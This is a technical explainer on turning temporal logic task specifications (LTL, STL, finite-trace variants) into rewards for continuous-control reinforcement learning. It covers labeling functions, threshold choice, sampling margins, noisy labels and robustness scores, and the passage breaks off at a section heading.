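# Temporal logic task specifications as rewards for continuous control

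## What does a temporal logic specification say, and what is it meant to replace?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how conditions must hold over time, as in "eventually reach the goal" or "always stay clear of the obstacle". Computer scientists first used it to specify programs, and engineers later applied it to circuits and robots. More recently, researchers have used it in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward. The designer writes the robot's task as a formula and derives the reward from it, instead of writing the reward by hand.

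The tasks are in continuous control, where measurements and commands are real numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) simulated a small example, a three-joint arm moving in a plane. Its state is eight numbers (the joint angles, the joint velocities and the position of the arm's tip). Its action is a velocity for each joint, to which the simulator adds random noise.

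The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A policy is the controller's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return. Standard algorithms assume that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action.

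### Weighted sums and their coefficients

The arm had to bring its tip to a goal while avoiding two obstacles. For comparison with their logical reward, Li and colleagues used a weighted-sum reward of the kind that designers commonly write:

r = −c₁ · d_goal + c₂ · (d_obstacle1 + d_obstacle2)

The d's are distances from the arm's tip, and c₁ and c₂ are positive numbers that the designer chooses. The behaviour that gets the most reward depends on the ratio of these coefficients, even though the expression looks like a direct statement of the task. Moving one unit away from the goal lowers the reward by c₁ and adds at most 2c₂ from the obstacles. If c₁ is larger than 2c₂, the goal is the best place to be. If c₁ is smaller than 2c₂, an arm with enough room gets more reward by backing away from both the obstacles and the goal. A very small c₂ prevents this, but then a straight path through an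 obstacle barely lowers the reward. The expression doesn't include the radius of the obstacles, so no choice of coefficients makes the reward drop at the moment of collision.

Fixed bonuses and penalties have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues also tried a reward of +5 for each step within 0.2 of the goal and −2 for each step inside an obstacle. A shortcut that spends two steps inside an obstacle loses 4. If it gets the arm to the goal one step sooner, and the arm stays there until the episode ends, it gains 5, so its total reward is higher than if the arm had avoided the obstacle.

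Better tuning would repair that case, but Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, constructed one that no tuning of the penalty repairs. A robot must reach a goal without ever touching a bad state. One route passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal for certain. The other reaches the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the robot slips into a bad state and stays there forever. Only the second route can do what the designer wants, so it is the right choice for any p below 1. Suppose the goal is worth +1, each step in a bad state is worth −r, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. The penalties of being stuck add up to r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r, and the second route has the higher return only if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. At p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3, the left side is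 negative for every positive r, so no penalty works.

Littman and colleagues concede that the example is a bit contrived, but they report the same phenomenon in larger and more natural problems. They attribute it to the return adding up discounted visits to bad states, while the requirement only distinguishes zero visits from more than zero. They point out that a reward that also depends on whether a bad state has already occurred would solve the problem. So the example is evidence against Markovian rewards defined on the robot's own state, not against rewards in general.

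Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, call weighted-sum rewards "semantically ambiguous" because their meaning depends on the weights. They grant that such rewards have been good enough for humanoid walking and placing coat-hangers, tasks with little logical structure. Using an oven is harder because the robot must set the temperature and timer, let the oven preheat, open the door, put the dish in and close the door, in that order.

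### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas use propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as *a* for "the robot is in region A". A labeling function maps each continuous state to the set of propositions true in that state. This turns a trajectory into a sequence of sets, one per step, and the formulas apply to that sequence.

| Written | Read | True at step t when |
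|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false at t |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | both are true at t |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ | at least one is true at t |
| φ → ψ | if φ, then ψ | φ is false at t or ψ is true at t |
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at t + 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at t or at some later step |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at t and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at t or some later step, and φ is true at every step from t up to that one |

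Many papers write ◇, □ and ○ for F, G and X. Some definitions differ from everyday English. "Eventually" includes the present step. "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, is false if ψ never becomes true, however long φ holds. An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so a robot can satisfy "whenever A, then B" by never letting A happen, which is called vacuous satisfaction.

A formula is true or false of a single trajectory. Because of noise, one policy produces many trajectories, so the natural aim is to find the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. For the robot with the two routes, Littman and colleagues write ¬b U g, which means that the robot must reach the goal and avoid bad states until then. The first route satisfies this formula with probability 0 and the second with probability 1 − p, which is the ranking the designer wanted, whatever the value of p.

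### Signal temporal logic

LTL counts steps but can't express distances or times in seconds. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for real-valued signals. Where LTL has a proposition, STL can have a predicate, which is a numerical inequality on the state such as d_goal < 0.2. Its temporal operators have time intervals. F[m,n] φ holds at time t if φ holds at some moment between t + m and t + n, and G[m,n] φ holds at t if φ holds throughout that interval. F≤n and G≤n are shorthand for F[0,n] and G[0,n]. STL has no "next" operator because continuous time has no next moment.

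The logic comes from circuit testing. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give the example of a signal x that must always stay below 6 in absolute value. In addition, whenever a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300:

G( |x| < 6 ∧ (trigger rises → F≤600 G≤300 |x| < 1) )

The inner interval is measured from the moment |x| settles, not from the trigger, so the required quiet stretch may end as late as 900 units after the trigger. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) describes STL as well suited to time-critical control for such reasons, and also because it has a robustness score, a number that measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula.

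Definitions of the timed "until" differ on when the first condition must begin to hold, so a designer has to know which one the software implements. Suppose a robot's task is "avoid C until you reach A, some time between second 5 and second 10". Under Maler and Ničković's definition, the robot must avoid C from the start. Under the definition in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), it must avoid C only from second 5, so it may cross C before then.

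### From English to formulas

Here are five household requirements with their formulas.

| Kind | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Never bump into the table. | G ¬table |
| Sequence | Pick up the cup, then bring it to the sink. | F(cup ∧ F sink) |
| Deadline | Be at the charger within 60 seconds and stay there for 300. | F≤60 G≤300 (d_charger < 0.2) |
| Recurring duty | Keep coming back to check the hall. | G F hall |
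| Conditional | Whenever the doorbell rings, go to the door. | G(bell → F door) |

Short templates like these cover many tasks. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) derived 22 patterns from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature, and could obtain 1,154 of 1,251 existing specifications from them. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) draws on that catalogue for its templates, which include visiting, patrolling, avoiding and reacting. Standard learning problems can be written the same way. Littman and colleagues translate cart pole, where a cart must keep a pole from falling, as G ¬dropped, and the taxi problem as picking up a passenger and then delivering them.

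The sequence template doesn't stop a robot from visiting a later location early. Menghi and colleagues discuss a robot that should visit the kitchen and then the office, for which an expert might well write F(kitchen ∧ F office). A robot that looks into the office first, goes to the kitchen and then returns to the office also satisfies this formula. To forbid the early visit, the designer has to add ¬office U kitchen.

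Now take a robot that must reach region A, then region B, and never enter region C. With *a*, *b* and *c* for being in each region, and with regions that do not overlap, the formula is

F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c

An early pass through B does this robot no harm, so the looser sequence is enough. A trajectory that visits B, A and B again satisfies the formula, and would violate it if the designer added ¬b U a. A trajectory that visits A, C and B violates it in either version. G ¬c also stays in force after the robot has reached B. With distances in metres to the centre of each region, and with deadlines, an STL version is

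F≤30( d_A < 0.2 ∧ F≤30 d_B < 0.2 ) ∧ G≤60 d_C > 0.5

which allows 30 seconds to reach A and another 30 to reach B.

### When the episode ends

Classical LTL describes infinite sequences. A finite stretch of such a sequence can refute G ¬c (c never occurs) but cannot confirm it, and it can confirm F b (b eventually occurs) but cannot refute it. Because training episodes end, many learning papers use a finite-trace logic.

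The best-known variant is LTLf, which keeps the syntax of LTL but interprets it over finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that this changes what some formulas mean. "Always" now means until the last step, and X φ is false at the last step because no next step exists. G F φ and F G φ, which differ on infinite sequences, both mean "φ holds at the last step". An instruction to keep checking the hall therefore only requires the robot to be in the hall when the episode ends. The doorbell rule keeps its intended meaning, since the robot must still answer each ring before the end, and so does the formula for regions A, B and C.

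In 2016, Li and colleagues devised truncated linear temporal logic, a finite-trace language whose operators need no time bounds. They specified the arm's task as F G(d_goal < 0.2), which they described as eventually always staying at the goal, together with always avoiding both obstacles. On a finite trajectory, the arm satisfies the goal formula if it is within 0.2 of the goal at the final step, whatever it did earlier. A designer who wants the tip to stay there for some time has to specify how long.

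Infinite horizons also make it difficult to learn from trials which actions satisfy a formula. Littman and colleagues show this for G g, which requires staying in a good state forever. An action that never leaves the good state satisfies the formula with probability 1, while one that leaves it extremely rarely satisfies it with probability 0, yet no bounded number of trials is enough to tell them apart.

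### The promise and the doubt

Proponents promise that the designer can write what must hold and a fixed procedure will produce the reward. Li and colleagues say that in the arm experiment "the user needs only to specify" the formula, and the reward function follows automatically. One method computes a robustness score from the trajectory; the other translates the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks progress and issues reward. Littman and colleagues also hope that a specification, unlike a set of reward values, would carry over unchanged to a new environment. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) aim for a framework that requires only a formula and "an assignment of values to constants".

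A specification may only move the designer's choices elsewhere. The STL formula for regions A, B and C removes the coefficients c₁ and c₂, but the designer now has to choose the constants 0.2, 0.5, 30 and 60. If the formula uses propositions, somebody also has to program the labeling function, and Olivieri and colleagues warn that hand-made ones are error-prone and make the formulas harder to interpret. Li and colleagues describe a problem with deadlines, using the example of a robot that has to put a beer in the fridge. If the time bound on one subtask is badly chosen, the robot may find no satisfying policy because its hardware is too slow, even though it could do the job.

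Li and colleagues also ran into the problem of scale in an experiment with a real robot that put bread into a toaster. The gripper's opening ranged from 0 to 100, so they had to normalise its part of the score by hand to match the other predicates. Otherwise, the learner might have focused on only one subtask. Liao, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards*, considers this a drawback of the method because the designer has to balance weights between the events in the formula.

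## How are logical propositions tied to continuous measurements?

The letters in a formula such as F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c stand for propositions that are true or false, while a robot's sensors produce numbers. Predicates connect the two through an inequality f(s) ≥ c, where f computes one number from the state s and c is a constant threshold (unrelated to the proposition *c*). A predicate divides the state space into states where the inequality holds and states where it fails, with the border at f(s) = c. For example, "within 0.2 m of the centre of A" becomes −d_A ≥ −0.2, where d_A is the distance to that centre. Some definitions use a strict inequality, which changes the result only on the border.

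A distance predicate defines a circle in the plane. To define a box, the designer joins several inequalities with "and". In their toaster experiment, Li and colleagues defined the table, the toaster and the slot as boxes, each with a lower and an upper limit on the gripper's x, y and z coordinates.

The labeling function evaluates all the predicates and returns the propositions whose inequalities hold:

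L(s) = { p : f_p(s) ≥ c_p }

In the running example, let A be a circle of radius 0.2 m around the point (1, 0) and C a circle of radius 0.5 m around (2, 0). Let B be a box this time, with x between 1.8 and 2.2 and y between 0.8 and 1.2. Four measurements of a robot's position then give these labels:

| Position | Distance to centre of A | Inside box B? | Distance to centre of C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
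| (0, 0) | 1.00 | no | 2.00 | ∅ |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.14 | no | 1.10 | {a} |
| (1.4, 0.6) | 0.72 | no | 0.85 | ∅ |
| (1.9, 0.9) | 1.27 | yes | 0.91 | {b} |

The sequence ∅, {a}, ∅, {b} satisfies the formula. A shortcut from A to B through (1.6, 0.2) would violate it, because the path would pass 0.45 m from the centre of C and produce the label {c}. Three propositions allow eight labels, but only four occur because these regions don't overlap. The formula doesn't distinguish between states with the same label.

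States that differ only in ways the predicates don't measure get the same label. For the simulated arm, d_goal < 0.2 restricts only the position of the tip, so an arm that sweeps through the goal at full speed gets the same label as one that has stopped there. If the task is to stop at the goal, the designer needs another predicate for speed.

Definitions of the labeling function also differ in their inputs. In much of the work on reward machines (finite-state machines that take propositions as input and output rewards), the function also takes the action and the next state, so a proposition can stand for an event such as "the robot has just dug here". *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) extends the input to the whole history. Its propositions can be STL formulas about the recent past, which count as true when their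 robustness score passes a chosen value.

Olivieri and colleagues put the inequalities into the formula itself so that the designer doesn't have to write a labeling function by hand. A general-purpose solver decides at each step which inequalities hold. In their warehouse example, the formula requires the robot to be within distance r of an object whose ID is H123 and whose weight is below 10, and anyone can check these conditions by reading the formula.

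A designer can still fill in such a formula wrongly. In the parking example, a car must visit two points without entering an unsafe area, and the avoidance part amounts to G(x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max), which requires x to stay between the two constants at all times. The constants must therefore mark the edges of the band where the car may drive. If the designer entered the edges of the unsafe area instead, the formula would require the car to stay inside that area.

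### Choosing the threshold

Reducing the goal radius from 0.2 m to 0.05 m changes one number in the specification, but it also changes the task. The goal circle shrinks to a sixteenth of its area, so a robot that stops 10 cm from the centre would fail the new task despite completing the original one.

The radius also affects how often an untrained policy succeeds by accident, which is the way many learners first discover a goal. The size of the effect depends on how the robot moves. If it starts 1 m from the centre of A and drives straight in a random direction, it crosses a circle of radius r metres around that centre with probability arcsin(r)/π, which is 6.4% for a radius of 0.2 m and 1.6% for 0.05 m. If it must then find an equal circle around B in the same way, from 1 m away, its chance of doing both is about 1 in 240 with the larger radius and 1 in 3,900 with the smaller.

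The drop is steeper if the robot has to be at A when the episode ends. If random commands make it equally likely to end up anywhere in a 2 m by 2 m area, its chance of being at A is the fraction of the area that the circle covers, which is 3.1% for the large circle and 0.2% for the small one.

A generous threshold therefore makes learning easier, but it may no longer express what the designer wants. For comparison, Li and colleagues wrote a conventional reward for the toaster task, in which the gripper should open once it is within 3 cm of the slot's centre. With a threshold of 20 cm, the robot could drop the bread beside the toaster and still meet the condition. Obstacle thresholds have the same problem. If d_C measures the distance to the robot's centre, the 0.5 m threshold has to cover the robot's width as well as the size of the obstacle.

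### Measuring a stand-in

Sometimes the robot doesn't measure what the designer cares about. In the toaster experiment, the state had 21 numbers: the joint angles and velocities, the position and orientation of the gripper, and how far it was open. Li and colleagues chose not to track the bread. Their formula required the gripper to reach the slot, stay closed until then and open afterwards, while avoiding the table and the toaster. If the bread slipped out halfway, the robot could still satisfy the formula.

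The simulated arm has a similar gap. Its obstacle predicates measure the distance from the arm's tip to the obstacle, so the elbow can pass through an obstacle without violating them. To rule this out, the designer would have to measure the distance from the obstacle to the nearest point on the arm.

Such stand-ins are often sensible, because a gripper is easier to track than a slice of bread. They work as long as the measured quantity correlates with the intended one. Training can break that correlation, since a policy may learn to exploit the difference between the two.

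### Events between samples

A digital controller evaluates predicates only at its sampling times. Li and colleagues sent commands to the toaster robot at 20 Hz. At that rate, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 0.1 m between samples. If it drives straight across a forbidden strip 4 cm wide, no sample falls inside the strip in 60% of crossings, so the labels show no violation.

Sampling causes less trouble for large regions than for small goals. A robot at this speed can clip the edge of C between two samples, but on a straight path it gets at most 2.5 mm inside the circle undetected. If the robot crosses a goal of radius 0.2 along a random line, the samples miss the visit about 1% of the time. At radius 0.05 they miss it 21% of the time, which makes accidental successes even rarer.

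For simple formulas, sampling causes errors in only one direction. A sample inside A proves that the robot reached A, so "eventually a" is true in continuous time if it is true of the samples. But the robot could enter C between samples, so "always not c" needs a safety margin. At a top speed of 2 m/s, the robot is always within 0.05 m of its position at the nearest sample, so if d_C is above 0.55 at every sample, it is above 0.5 at all times. In general, the margin is half the sampling period times the top speed.

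*Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) proves that a controller that works for tightened labels also works for the original ones if the margin is at least (M + δ)τ/2. Here τ is the sampling period, and M + δ takes the place of the speed in the calculation above. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) also notes that samples can establish satisfaction in continuous time only if the sampling and the signal meet certain conditions.

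The margin reduces the robot's room to move. Adding 5 cm to each obstacle shrinks a 12 cm gap between two of them to 2 cm, so the robot may be unable to satisfy the formula with the margin even if it could satisfy the original. The designer can reduce the margin by sampling faster or limiting the robot's speed.

Another option is to interpolate between samples to obtain a continuous signal, as Gómez Ruiz and colleagues do. Linear interpolation reveals a strip crossed between samples if the signal is position, because the line between two points on either side passes through the strip. It misses the crossing if the signal is distance to the strip, since both readings are positive and the line between them never reaches zero.

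### Labels from imperfect perception

So far, we have assumed that the robot's state is known exactly at each sample. A robot that relies on cameras has to estimate which propositions are true, and some of those estimates will be wrong.

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much wrong labels hurt policies trained only with correct ones. They trained ten agents in each of two grid worlds, using a correct reward machine. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button and then looks for a cookie that appears in one of two rooms. In SymbolWorld, it reads a symbol and must go to the matching one. During testing, they altered each label with a fixed probability by removing one proposition or replacing it with a random one.

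| Share of labels altered | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

All of the failures in SymbolWorld came from agents going to the wrong symbol, although the results there look robust. If a label is wrong when the agent reads its instruction, the reward machine enters the state for a different goal, and later correct labels don't fix this. The numbers come from small grids and purely random errors, so they are weak evidence of how often a real robot would fail.

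Even an accurate detector can be unreliable for rare events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes an office grid with 108 cells, two of which contain coffee machines. The sensor reports a machine in 99% of readings taken in those two cells and in 1% of readings taken elsewhere. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, 10,800 readings produce on average 198 correct detections and 106 false alarms, so only 65% of detections are correct.

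Parac and colleagues therefore have the agent assign a probability to each state of the reward machine instead of committing to one. After one detection, the agent assigns 0.65 to "has coffee" and 0.35 to "still needs coffee", and the policy receives these probabilities as input. The reward is the increase in the probability that the task is complete, minus the increase in the probability that it has failed. They report that policies trained this way did about as well as ones using handcrafted reward machines, even though their method also had to learn the machine from noisy labels. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded.

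Updating probabilities in this way can go wrong when errors repeat. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) describes a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. Suppose it digs in a square that it believes has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it digs there again and treats the second dig as independent evidence, its belief that it has gold rises to 51%, and after k digs to 1 − 0.7^k. The true probability stays at 30%, because the square either contains gold or doesn't. In the paper's experiments, agents that updated their beliefs this way dug repeatedly in the same square.

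Rounding each label to true or false is simpler but discards the uncertainty. This worked well in the gridworld of *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) when all the errors were small, but failed whenever one was large enough to push an estimate across the rounding threshold.

Li, Chen and colleagues got the best results by accounting for correlated errors. In the mining problem, their agent updated its belief only the first time it dug in a square. In three harder environments, they trained a neural network to predict the reward machine's state directly from the history, so that it could learn which errors are correlated. Two were grid worlds with images, and in the third a simulated robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. In all four environments, the policies performed about as well as policies with access to the true labels. But the networks were trained on correctly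 labelled data (2,000 episodes in each of the three environments), and each network predicts the states of only one reward machine. A new formula would therefore need a new network, which loses some of the convenience of writing tasks as formulas.

A general vision-language model could avoid this, because the designer can describe each proposition in words. Li, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, images from a grid world with a traffic light and asked it which propositions were true. GPT-4o had no training on the task, but its labels tracked the state of the reward machine on recorded trajectories nearly as well as those of a classifier trained on correct labels. They did not use it to train a policy. The images came from a simple grid, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o could judge whether a gripper is within 5 cm of a goal.

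The designer can also put the uncertainty into the predicate. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2021) defines predicates on the robot's belief, which is its probability distribution over states, such as "the probability of being in the unsafe set is below 0.1". The robot always has access to its own belief, so it can evaluate this predicate without error. But the guarantee is then about the belief. A robot that keeps the probability just below 0.1 at every step may still be quite likely to enter the unsafe set at some point in a long episode.

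### Margins from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a safety margin from past errors. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) applies it to the predicted airspeed of a simulated F-16. The designer fits a predictor, measures its errors on data not used for fitting, and finds the value q that a share 1 − δ of those errors don't exceed. A new true value then lies within q of its prediction with probability of about 1 − δ or more. The designer requires the predicate to hold for every value within q of the prediction.

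Suppose the robot estimates its distances from camera images, and the designer has 99 held-out errors and chooses δ = 0.1. Then q is the 90th smallest error, say 0.08 m. The requirement d_C > 0.5 becomes "the estimate is above 0.58", and d_A < 0.2 becomes "the estimate is below 0.12". A goal radius of 0.05 would be impossible to satisfy, because the estimated distance would have to be below −0.03. A designer who wants a goal that small has to improve the predictor first.

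The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it requires new errors to resemble the held-out ones. This restricts its use in reinforcement learning, because a policy that changes during training takes the robot to new places. Beirami and Islam calibrate only after training, on flights by the finished policy under normal conditions. They also describe enlarging q to allow for moderate changes in conditions.

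The probability applies to one prediction at a time, while a formula usually covers many steps. Beirami and Islam use δ = 0.30, so the interval for the next step should contain the true airspeed at least 70% of the time. Their controller looks six steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the predictor. Even if each of the six intervals had 70% coverage and the errors were independent, the chance that all six are right would be only 12%. To be 90% sure of all six without assuming independence, a designer would need a δ of about 0.017 per step, which requires a wider margin.

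### What wrong labels do to a guarantee

Suppose a policy satisfies the formula with probability p according to the labels. The verdict on a trajectory can be wrong only if at least one of its labels is wrong. If each label is wrong with probability at most ε and an episode has T steps, the true satisfaction probability is at least p − Tε, whether or not the errors are independent.

This guarantee is weak for long episodes. The STL version of the running example covers 60 seconds, which is 1,200 steps at 20 Hz. To lose at most five percentage points, the labels can be wrong at most once in 24,000 steps. With one error in 1,000 steps, Tε is 1.2, which is above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label in the episode at that rate is 70%. Classical LTL uses infinite sequences, where a wrong label is certain to occur eventually if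 independent errors occur at a constant rate.

In practice the loss can be much smaller, because many errors are harmless. Successful episodes in Nodari and Cerutti's CookieWorld took about 36 steps. If every altered label had caused the episode to fail, 1% noise would have reduced the success rate to about 70%, but the actual rate stayed above 98%.

The harm from a labeling error depends on the proposition and on whether the error is a false detection or a missed one. If *a* is detected before the robot has reached A, the robot heads for B and may never visit A. If a real visit to A is missed, the robot only loses time. For the forbidden region, a missed detection is worse because it hides a violation, while a false detection of *c* only causes a good trajectory to be rejected. A designer who can adjust the detectors should therefore require strong evidence for *a* and accept weak evidence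 for *c*.

Requiring two detections in a row also helps if the errors are independent. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, it reduces the expected number of false reports of *a* in 1,200 steps from 1.2 to about 0.001 and delays each report by 0.05 seconds. But a camera that mistakes a doormat for region A will probably make the same mistake in the next frame, so requiring a second detection hardly helps.

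## How does a robustness score turn a formula into a reward?

A labeling function reduces each measurement to true or false. A robot that passes 1 cm outside region A gets the same label as one that never leaves its starting point, so the labels don't show which came closer to completing the task. A robustness score keeps each margin f(s) − c, the amount by which the robot meets or misses the threshold c, and combines the margins into one number for the whole trajectory, which can serve as the reward.

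The idea of a robustness score comes from testing. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals that both meet the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One meets it so narrowly that a little noise breaks it, but a true-or-false verdict is the same for both. They defined their score for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler then added robustness in time, which is tolerance to events that come early or late. Jeannin, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic*, credit both pairs with defining and popularising the modern concept.

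### The rules

Write ρ(φ, t) for the score of formula φ at step t. The rules follow the structure of the formula:

| Formula | Score at step t |
|---|---|
| f(s) ≥ c | f(s_t) − c |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ → ψ | the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all steps t′ from t on |
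| F φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all steps t′ from t on |
| φ U ψ | the maximum over t′ of: the smallest of ρ(ψ, t′) and all ρ(φ, t″) with t ≤ t″ < t′ |

"And" and "always" take the minimum because a single failure makes them false, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum because a single success makes them true. If an operator has a time interval, the minimum or maximum covers only the steps in that interval. "φ until ψ" uses both. For each step t′ at which ψ might hold, it takes the minimum of ψ's robustness at t′ and φ's robustness at all earlier steps. The score is the maximum of these values over t′.

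*Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) uses a slightly stricter "until" that also requires φ to hold at t′. Its algorithm computes the score in time proportional to the number of samples, so scoring adds little to the time it takes to simulate an episode.

### Two trajectories scored by hand

The running example is F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c, with the circles A and C and the box B as before. The margin for a is 0.2 − d_A, and the margin for ¬c is d_C − 0.5. The condition b joins four inequalities with "and", so its margin is the smallest of x − 1.8, 2.2 − x, y − 0.8 and 1.2 − y.

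| Step | Position | Margin for a | Margin for b | Margin for ¬c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −0.80 | −1.80 | 1.50 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.06 | −0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | (1.4, 0.6) | −0.52 | −0.40 | 0.35 |
| 3 | (1.9, 0.9) | −1.07 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 4 | (2.0, 1.0) | −1.21 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The calculation starts with the innermost part of the formula, F b, whose score at each step is the largest margin for *b* from that step on. The robot is deepest inside B at the last step, so F b scores 0.20 at every step. The score of a ∧ F b is the smaller of 0.20 and the margin for *a*, which gives −0.80, 0.06, −0.52, −1.07 and −1.21. The outer F scores the largest of these, 0.06. G ¬c scores the smallest number in the last column, 0.35. The final "and" gives the trajectory the smaller of 0.06 and 0.35, so it scores 0.06.

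If the robot instead takes the earlier shortcut through (1.6, 0.2) at step 2, the margin for ¬c at that step is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. The first half of the formula still scores 0.06, but G ¬c scores −0.05, and so does the whole formula.

Bozkurt and colleagues print the rule for "and" with a maximum instead of the standard minimum, which is presumably a misprint. With a maximum, the shortcut would get a positive score and count as a success.

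In both trajectories, one margin at one moment sets the score. The satisfying robot would not raise its score by going deeper into B or staying further from C. Passing through the centre of A would raise it to 0.20, the maximum possible, because no point is more than 0.2 m inside A. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) describes such a ceiling for cart pole. Its specification requires the cart to stay within 0.1 of the centre and the pole within 12° of vertical, so even a perfectly centred cart and balanced pole score only 0.1. Researchers have since proposed revised scores that depend on more of the trajectory.

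### What the score guarantees

The score is sound, meaning that a trajectory satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. This clearly holds for a single predicate, and each rule preserves it. For example, the smaller of two scores is positive only if both are.

A score of exactly 0 does not determine whether the formula is satisfied. The predicates d_C > 0.5 and d_C ≥ 0.5 have the same margin, but a robot exactly 0.5 m from the centre of C violates the first and satisfies the second. Kapoor and colleagues count 0 as satisfied by convention. In *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues explain that without soundness, an unsafe controller can get a positive score and pass as safe. They also show that some published scores are not sound.

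The size of the score provides a second guarantee. Donzé and colleagues state that if a trajectory satisfies the formula with score ρ, every trajectory that stays less than ρ away from it at all times also satisfies the formula. The robot above that satisfied the formula could have been anywhere less than 5 cm from its actual position at every step and still have completed the task.

The margin can be read in metres because a robot that moves 5 cm changes its distance to a point by at most 5 cm. If the designer wrote the condition for A as 10 · d_A < 2, the task would be the same and the margin for *a* would be ten times as large, but the robot would have no more room for error. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by scoring each proposition with its signed distance, which is the distance to the edge of the region, positive inside and negative outside. For the box B at step 0, the score would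 be −1.97 instead of −1.80, because the nearest corner is 1.97 m away in a straight line.

Even with signed distances, the score can understate how much disturbance a trajectory tolerates. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always be between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the rule, but each interval on its own gives a margin of 1, and the score is the larger of the two margins, so it is also 1. This error is on the safe side because the trajectory tolerates more disturbance than the score indicates. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the score of a satisfying trajectory is exact if the formula uses only "and" and "always".

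The guarantee can also cover the time between samples, which was one of Fainekos and Pappas's aims. At 2 m/s and 20 samples per second, the safety margin from the previous section was 0.05 m, so a score above 0.05 in the running example shows that the robot also stayed out of C between samples. The five steps in the table are too far apart to support this conclusion.

Soundness applies only to a single trajectory as measured. A positive score can be misleading if a distance estimate is wrong or a predicate measures the wrong thing, and a positive score in one episode doesn't guarantee that the policy will satisfy the formula in other episodes. To assess the policy, a designer has to run it many times and count the positive scores. If all of 100 independent test episodes score above zero, the designer can be 95% confident that the policy's probability of satisfying the formula is at least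 97%.

### One reward per episode

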